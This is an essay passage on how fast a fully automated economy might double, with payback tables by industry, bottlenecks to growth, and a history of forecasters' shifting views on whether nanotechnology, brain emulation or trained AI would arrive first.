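In the first, people still do the physical work but AI tells them how. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better-trained workers could double physical output, better-run companies could triple it, and office workers who switched to manual jobs could double it again. They round the total to a tenfold gain, which would happen only once. The figures for workers and companies are based on real differences in pay and productivity, but the fact that some companies are better doesn't show that AI can make every company as good. Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of the gap between average and top factories.

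Robots then replace the workers and start building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double:

- American manufacturers added value in 2022 equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling in two years, or about 17 months if they reinvested continuously. Better management by AI could shorten this.
- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. New factories would lengthen this to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineers could bring it back to about one.

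They settle on roughly a year, although elsewhere in the note they say "a few years". The first figure agrees with Binder's, but the two results are not fully independent, because Binder was one of the people who suggested comparing value added with capital, and Davidson commented on Binder's series.

In the last stage, nanotechnology brings the doubling time down to days or weeks. The evidence for this stage is much weaker. Davidson and Hadshar rely partly on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. They also use experience curves, which show how much cheaper a product gets as companies make more of it. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

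If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. All the doublings together would take six years. Davidson and Hadshar extend the curves until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, and get doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is absurd, so the curves can't hold that far. They also cover only robots, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that slower progress in other equipment could hold growth back.

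Today's solar panels would also be too slow for this stage. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* commented that no law of physics requires panels to take a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder's design supports that point, but doublings in days would require more than panels that recover their energy faster.

### Why a single factory looks so fast

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson starts with factories that double capital in weeks or months and infers an economy that doubles every month or so. Binder's figures support the claim about factories but not the one about the economy. He calculated how long each industry would take to make enough of its own product to double its capacity, including what its suppliers use. He assumed round-the-clock staffing and left out capital that only people need.

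| Industry | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 18 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
| Electricity | 30 days |
| Oil and gas | 41 days |
| Whole economy | 317 days |

The steel industry can make the steel for its own expansion in 18 days. But it also needs new buildings, machines and power stations, and the industries that make those need steel too. It must therefore send most of its steel to other industries, just as the machine shops in the two-industry economy must send half of their machines to the steelworks. When every industry has to grow together, the payback time is more than ten months and the doubling time is about seven months.

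Hanson's range is therefore reasonable for a factory or an industry that can buy what it needs, but not for the economy as a whole.

Smaller machines might close some of the gap. An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a machine shop could copy itself in about a year. This fell to five weeks if the shop was shrunk to a fifth of its size, ran day and night, and used shorter-lived equipment. The engineer reasoned that most industrial processes run five times faster at that size, though ovens and electric motors do not. The calculation is rough, and the machines would still have to make full-sized goods eventually.

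### What could slow the doubling

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* questioned whether there would be enough demand, asking who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that whoever owned the factories could use the output for an arms race or to remake the world, and that there is no limit to how expensive such projects can get. The first reader thought these were unusual cases. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary customers could sustain demand for at least three doublings. The objection is stronger after that, since earlier growth modes lasted for seven or more doublings.

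People might also prefer to consume more and invest less. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, but he expects competition to push reinvestment higher. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything, one that did so would be more than twice as large after two years as one that reinvested half. This shows which country would get ahead, but it is only indirect evidence of how much people would choose to save.

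Regulation could stop automation altogether, though Binder, like Hanson, doubts that every country would keep to a ban. Slow permits would have a smaller effect. In Binder's model, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years if buildings took two years on average to come into use. But his forecast of four to eight months assumes that companies never wait for a permit.

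A few slow inputs are probably a more serious problem. Readers worried that chipmakers could not double their most advanced production every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could use less advanced chips and build extra factories to make up for long waits. He conceded that his data might hide a product that is slow to make inside a larger industry. Like land, such a product could hold back growth despite its small share of costs.

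Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder responds with the same arithmetic as the weak-link argument. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then, but his tables contain no evidence about that. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

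### A year, a month or a week

| Doubling time | What would have to double | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 years | A fully automated economy with today's methods | Official data on American industry, plus assumed costs for robots and computing |
| 4 to 8 months | The same economy with rearranged or older methods | Official data back to 1947, plus engineering guesses |
| 1 to 5 weeks | Solar power, or a miniature machine shop | Designs that nobody has built |
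| Days or weeks | Very small or very advanced robots | Animals and extrapolated experience curves |

With existing production methods, the economy could double about every year once machines do all the work, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels or with ordinary saving. That is ten times faster than today's growth, though the first doubling would be slower, taking perhaps four years. Monthly doublings would require new ways to make nearly everything, and factories that start work within weeks of the decision to build them. No data on existing industry show that a whole economy could do this, and weekly doublings are even more speculative.

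## Which candidate was expected first, and what changed minds?

Nearly all recent forecasts of an economy that copies its own factories assume that trained AI will replace the workers. Thirty years ago, that was one opinion among several. Some enthusiasts expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive first and make the other technologies possible. Hanson argued for more than two decades that brain emulation would probably come before designed AI.

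### The 1990s: nanotechnology as the supplier

Much of the early argument took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a small group who hoped technology would let people live far longer, become more intelligent and settle space. They and the writers they read disagreed about the order in which the technologies would arrive.

Hans Moravec expected robots to come first. When he wrote *After Life* (1989), the cost of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain's processing power in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he considered how to develop the software. He called imitating nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain is so tedious. Conventional AI had copied some kinds of reasoning, but he thought this was about a millionth of the problem.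 He expected more from robots that gained abilities a few at a time, roughly as animals had. He predicted they would have the computing power of a reptile in the 2000s, a simple mammal in the 2010s, a primate in the 2020s and a human in the 2030s.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Superhuman intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or improved human biology, and most of these routes depended on better hardware. Without it, he expected only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", in effect a one-time gain rather than lasting faster growth.

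Nanotechnology seemed likely to provide the hardware for both machine intelligence and uploading. According to Elon University's collection of old predictions, Drexler wrote in *Wired* in 1993 that devices would shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, and that a million of that era's supercomputers could then fit in a pocket. With that much computing power, programmers might not need to understand intelligence very well. Machines small enough to reach single neurons also looked like ideal scanners for uploading.

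Broderick (2002), in *Paths to the Singularity*, reposted a 1996 essay in which Dan Clemmensen compared nanotechnology, genetic engineering, brain implants and AI. Clemmensen thought nanotechnology could build the machinery for any of the others, but that, if it came first, it would change the world mainly by producing enormous numbers of computers. He found traditional AI research disappointing. He favoured a partnership between people and software on the internet, controlled with a joystick and a microphone, because it needed no new theory of how minds work.

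Some established AI researchers were interested too. Marvin Minsky, who had helped to found the field of AI and was an adviser to the Foresight Institute, spoke about computing in an age of molecular manufacturing in *Virtual Molecular Reality* (Minsky 1995). Drexler introduced him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded an institute to study the risks of AI, was seventeen when he estimated in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky 1996) how soon computers would match human researchers. He assumed that the brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second and that existing computers could perform 10¹². If their power doubled every eighteen months, they would match human researchers in about 25 years. Computers would then do the research themselves and work faster after each doubling, so the next doubling would take eighteen months, the one after it nine, and so on. The infinite series would be over in three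 years, in about 2025, before nanotechnology had become familiar. He added that these arguments were "actually totally implausible".

Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) thought nanotechnology was closer than AI. He gave even odds of nanotechnology by about 2010, AI by 2020 and uploading by 2040, assuming in each case that none of the other technologies had arrived. He feared that nanotechnology would soon lead to a war that could kill everyone, so he wanted to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He saw no chance of achieving uploading before nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, he hoped programmers would already have designed a crude AI that could make up for its stupidity by searching through far more possibilities on computers built with nanotechnology.

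A member of the Extropian list posting as den Otter thought Yudkowsky's date for uploading, 2040, was much too late. If nanotechnology arrived in 2015, den Otter expected uploading by 2020, about when Yudkowsky expected AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, replied that the 2040 date assumed no nanotechnology. Once nanotechnology existed, he expected a working lunar colony after two years and uploading after four. Yudkowsky had taken the 2040 date from an article by Ralph Merkle, but when he checked, he found that the article didn't give that date. It only described how to get a wiring diagram of a brain, which Yudkowsky doubted would be enough to run the brain.

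In 1998 Hanson tried to arrange a more careful debate. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Bostrom, one of the thirteen, explained why he expected nanotechnology to lead fairly soon to superintelligence. He guessed that once computers were built with nanotechnology, people might create AI within a few years, using methods such as neural networks. If the software proved too hard, he thought the first superintelligences might be uploads.

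These opinions came from a tiny group. When Yudkowsky claimed that many AI researchers and nanotechnologists shared his views, Hanson asked why he could find no coherent published analysis supporting explosive growth. Another member of the list, Peter McCluskey, doubted that more than half a dozen people qualified. Hanson also noted that Drexler had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come but, as far as he knew, had not defended them in public.

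One of the thirteen commentators pointed out that forecasters had changed their minds several times. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and were now plotting computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history had seemed to lead up to a curve that was about to peak.

### 2000 to 2011: Hanson puts emulation first

Over the next few years nanotechnology became respectable, but Drexler's version of it did not. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) described a Foresight Institute conference that had finally attracted prominent scientists, with the Nobel laureate Steven Chu as keynote speaker, and asked whether the field would leave Drexler behind. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* about the dangers of molecular manufacturing. According to the Foresight Institute, which was on Drexler's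 side, Smalley saw such fears as a threat to government funding. In *Wired article on Drexler*, Finney (2004) told the Extropians about a "sad article" on Drexler's declining standing. Others remained confident. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) expected molecular assembly to be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s.

In his 1994 essay on uploads, Hanson gave a different reason for not putting nanotechnology first. He wrote that so much else might change before and during the development of nanotechnology or space travel that it was hard to say how either would affect ordinary people. The effects of uploads seemed much clearer to him. At that point he claimed only that uploads might come first if AI was hard. Computers as powerful as the brain might arrive long before anyone knew how to program them to think, he wrote, even though software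 had improved enough that people could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners had.

Hanson named no technology when he announced the revised version of his growth-mode paper in 2000, but by 2004 he had done so. In the essay that Finney reposted, he wrote that at past rates of progress it could take centuries to write software that does almost everything people do, while uploads seemed likely within about half a century.

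In this argument, one technology needs better versions of known tools, while the other needs ideas nobody has had yet. The first is easier to forecast, because one can extrapolate how fast scanners and computers are improving, but it won't necessarily come sooner. If nobody knows which ideas the second is missing, finding them could take ten years or three hundred.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They differed only modestly on which kind would come first, with Hanson favouring emulation and Yudkowsky favouring AI that people write directly. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI could go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

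Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from those of other apes, but humans have had a vastly greater effect on the world. Hanson thought that intelligence depends mostly on a huge stock of knowledge and useful tricks. He argued that no single project could gather all of it, so progress would spread through the economy as it always had. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer.

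The AI that developers built fits neither forecast very well. Hanson correctly expected it to need an enormous amount of knowledge, but large networks learned that knowledge from text, so programmers didn't have to type it in. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before emulation, but the successful systems owe more to computing power and data than to the kind of design he had in mind. By then he had given up his early work, and he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

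Nanotechnology was still part of the discussion. In July 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks how likely various disasters were before 2100. The table gives the median answers.

| Cause | At least a million deaths | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
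| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| An accident with nanotechnology | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The survey was informal and concerned danger, which is only loosely related to growth. Still, people who expected a one-in-four chance of a million deaths from nanotechnological weapons must have thought there was a fair chance that such weapons would exist this century. Twelve years later, in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, gave AI a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Unlike the survey, his table of estimates did not list nanotechnology separately.

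### 2012 to 2020: neural networks start to work

In 2012 Hanson began asking experienced AI researchers how far their own speciality had come in the previous twenty years. They typically said it had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

He asked only a few people, and it is hard to judge how much of the way to a goal a field has come when nobody has reached it. The timing was also unlucky, because he published the first answers in August 2012, just before neural networks had a major success. That autumn, one from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Most image-recognition researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

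Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies from four groups. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches might contribute most to it, and allowed more than one answer.

| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
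| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |

Developers have since made most of their progress by combining neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, and each of these was chosen by fewer than half of the respondents. Emulation was chosen by 29 percent overall, but the share differed sharply between groups. Among people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a field that then attracted many futurists, 46 percent chose it. None of the 29 respondents from the hundred most-cited AI researchers did.

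Brain emulation seemed to get its best chance in January 2013, when the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a model of the human brain within a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management. Markram lost control of the project in 2015, and his successors concentrated on brain atlases and shared computing tools. When the project ended in September 2023, it had cost about 600 million euros and had not simulated a whole human brain.

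This failure is weaker evidence against emulation than it looks, because Markram did not intend to scan and copy one person's brain. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex, and filled in most of the connections from statistical rules because nobody had mapped them. Even a complete human brain built that way would not have had anyone's memories or skills. But the project showed how far ambitions exceeded the available data, and it probably made governments less willing to pay for another attempt.

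Bostrom considered five paths to superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014): AI, whole brain emulation, biological improvement of people, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He expected biological improvement to be feasible but slow, and doubted that brain implants would help healthy people much. He thought AI would probably produce superintelligence first, but that emulation had some chance. He thought emulation would almost certainly not succeed within fifteen years, because it still needed several difficult inventions. AI might need only the right idea, which someone could in principle find at any time. Hanson had used this same difference to argue for emulation, but Bostrom took it as a reason to expect more surprises from AI.

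Hanson still expected the technologies to arrive in the same order. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expected emulation within about a century, up from the half-century he had given in 2004. He and Keller Scholl (2020) also looked for signs that AI was already changing work. They examined how automated more than 800 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019 and found no sign of a revolution in automation, though their data end before businesses could try language models.

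In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked readers of an online forum which technologies other than human-level AI could make the world economy double in under eight years, or grow by at least 9 percent a year. His own list included fusion power, asteroid mining, robots and 3D printing. None of them convinced him, because energy and materials had become far cheaper over two centuries while American growth rates had hardly changed.

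Readers suggested cloning, better government, drugs that raise intelligence, and better management. One cited an experiment in which Indian companies became 17 percent more productive within a year of improving their management. Kokotajlo replied that clones couldn't start work for 25 years, and that poorer countries would grow quickly only until they caught up with richer ones. He agreed that molecular manufacturing would be enough. But he thought that if it came before human-level AI, someone would use it to build computers powerful enough to create that AI before the first year of 9 percent growth. In 1999, Yudkowsky had planned for much the same thing.

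Even after Kokotajlo had ruled out human-level AI as an answer, the reply he liked best, on a forum full of people interested in the subject, was a more limited kind of AI. Software and robots would take over one kind of task after another, without any single machine that could do everything. The reply cited British growth per person, which had risen from 0.4 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century to 2.4 percent in the second half of the twentieth through a great many improvements. Kokotajlo objected that people had been writing software for seventy years while growth had, if anything, slowed.

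### 2021 to 2026: forecasts built on trained AI

Hanson's 1998 growth model applied to any machine that could replace a worker, whether programmed or scanned from a brain. Newer forecasts are more specific. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, circulated a draft report on when someone could afford to train an AI model that could raise world growth about tenfold. Her main inputs were the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and how much developers would spend.

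In 2023 Tom Davidson combined similar inputs with a model of the economy. His median forecast was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all mental tasks to being able to do all of them. By 2023, forecasters were treating trained AI as the starting point and debating how fast it would spread.

Surveys of AI researchers moved in the same direction. In 2022, researchers gave even odds that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, Katja Grace and colleagues put the same question to a much larger group, and the date moved to 2047. When they asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Because they are 69 years apart, neither deserves much trust as a date, although both were earlier than in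 the previous year's survey.

Hanson now rarely bases forecasts on his argument that emulation might come before AI, though he does not seem to have retracted it. In April 2023 he suggested in the magazine *Quillette* that people buy insurance against machines taking most jobs, an argument that did not rely on emulation. Since then he has written a good deal about falling birth rates. He expects innovation to slow drastically as the population shrinks, unless machines that can replace people arrive first.

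Drexler has revised his views more. In 1993 he promised that nanotechnology would supply the computers. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), he described factories that would build with atomic precision and regretted the attention his early replicators had attracted. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI would develop as a large collection of specialised services that automate research, including AI research, and need not be a single self-improving machine. More recently, he has argued in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that AI has removed important obstacles to advanced nanotechnology, and he now expects AI to help develop it.

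Few people still forecast emulation before AI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have generally given it only a few percent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Some people now want emulation sooner because of the risks from AI. In 2023 the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Oxford on whether faster progress towards emulation could reduce those risks. On current cost trends, a human connectome is unlikely before the 2090s, so for emulation to come first would take either a breakthrough in brain mapping or a long delay in AI.

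### Why opinion moved

Deep learning was the most important cause, because it removed Hanson's main reason for expecting slow progress in AI. He had assumed that people would have to write most of the software. Training let them produce it with computing power instead, so AI began to improve as predictably as he had expected scanners and computers to improve.

Faster hardware alone would not have changed many people's views. Moravec's estimate of the brain's power comes to about ten trillion calculations per second. Supercomputers passed that in the early 2000s and graphics cards for home computers did so in about 2017, both well before his dates. A supercomputer reached Yudkowsky's figure of 10¹⁷ in 2018, slightly ahead of his date. The forecasters predicted computing power surprisingly well but were mostly wrong about what would follow from it. None of these machines developed a mind, and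 robots are still far behind Moravec's schedule.

The other candidates also fell behind. The dates Yudkowsky and Drexler gave for nanotechnology passed while chemists were still learning to place single pairs of carbon atoms. Some people had expected nanotechnology to supply the computers for AI, but ordinary chipmakers supplied them instead. Emulation missed no firm deadline, but over the years Hanson moved his expected date further into the future. These delays don't show that the technologies are much harder than AI, because nobody spent comparable amounts on them.

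In 2024 alone, four American technology companies spent more than $200 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. This was roughly 300 times what the Human Brain Project had cost in ten years. The US government has spent tens of billions on nanotechnology since 2001, but very little of it went to machines that position molecules. Success in AI attracted investment, and the investment also produced some of that success, since training the largest models is so expensive. AI could attract this money because each improvement gave companies something to sell, whereas nobody will pay for a partial brain emulation except as research.

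Some of the apparent change also comes from asking different people. The Extropians of the 1990s knew a lot about nanotechnology and included several of its main advocates. Recent surveys go to people who publish on AI, who may overestimate their own field or know little about the others. The best evidence of a real change is therefore individuals who changed their minds. Drexler came to treat AI as the technology that speeds up nanotechnology, although he had strong reasons to prefer the older view that nanotechnology would come first. His change of mind is stronger evidence than a survey of AI researchers, whose own field the new view favors.

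### One technology bringing on another

In the 1990s, people expected nanotechnology to lead to AI, uploads and lunar colonies. Now AI is helping to develop the other three, though to very different degrees.

AI has helped most with brain mapping, where trained networks trace neurons that people used to trace by hand. In molecular design, AI can now predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones, work that earned David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 1981, Drexler had proposed designing proteins as a first step towards molecular machines. But proteins are soft and mostly work in water, so designing them well is still far from building a molecular factory with stiff parts.

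The effect on space industry is smallest. In December 2025, NASA engineers used an AI model to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. This saves skilled workers time, but it does not turn Martian soil into products.

The candidates are therefore less like rivals than they were. They still compete for money and scientists, and emulation and AI are competing ways to replace workers. But an advance in AI now makes each of the others more likely, and calling one of them the driver of a new growth mode requires a definition of "driver".

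A technology does not drive a new growth mode just because it comes first in the chain of technologies leading to it. AI depends on chips and chips depend on electricity, which Hanson counts as part of the industrial mode, so following the chain leads back too far. An earlier technology may also bring a change forward without being its cause. If nanotechnology had arrived in 2010, as Yudkowsky feared, and its computers had led to AI in 2015 instead of 2020, the new growth mode would have started five years earlier, but it would have started anyway.

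A better test is to remove one technology at a time and see whether growth still speeds up. The table shows the results for machine workers and nanofactories, using the growth estimates from earlier sections.

| | Today's kinds of factory | Nanofactories |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the work** | Output doubles every 15 to 20 years | A large one-time gain, perhaps over decades |
| **Machines do the work** | Output doubles every 1 to 2 years | Output might double in weeks |

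If machine workers and nanofactories both arrived, removing the nanofactories would slow growth but leave it far faster than today's, while removing the machine workers would return it to something like the old rate after the one-time gain. By this test, machine workers drive the new growth mode, and nanofactories affect how fast it is. This would hold even if AI designed the nanofactories or ran on computers they made.

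The test gives a less satisfying answer for emulation. If AI could already do every job, adding emulations would make little difference to growth. If AI mapped the brain but could not do most jobs, emulations would do them. Removing either technology would then prevent the change, so it would be arbitrary to call only one of them the driver.
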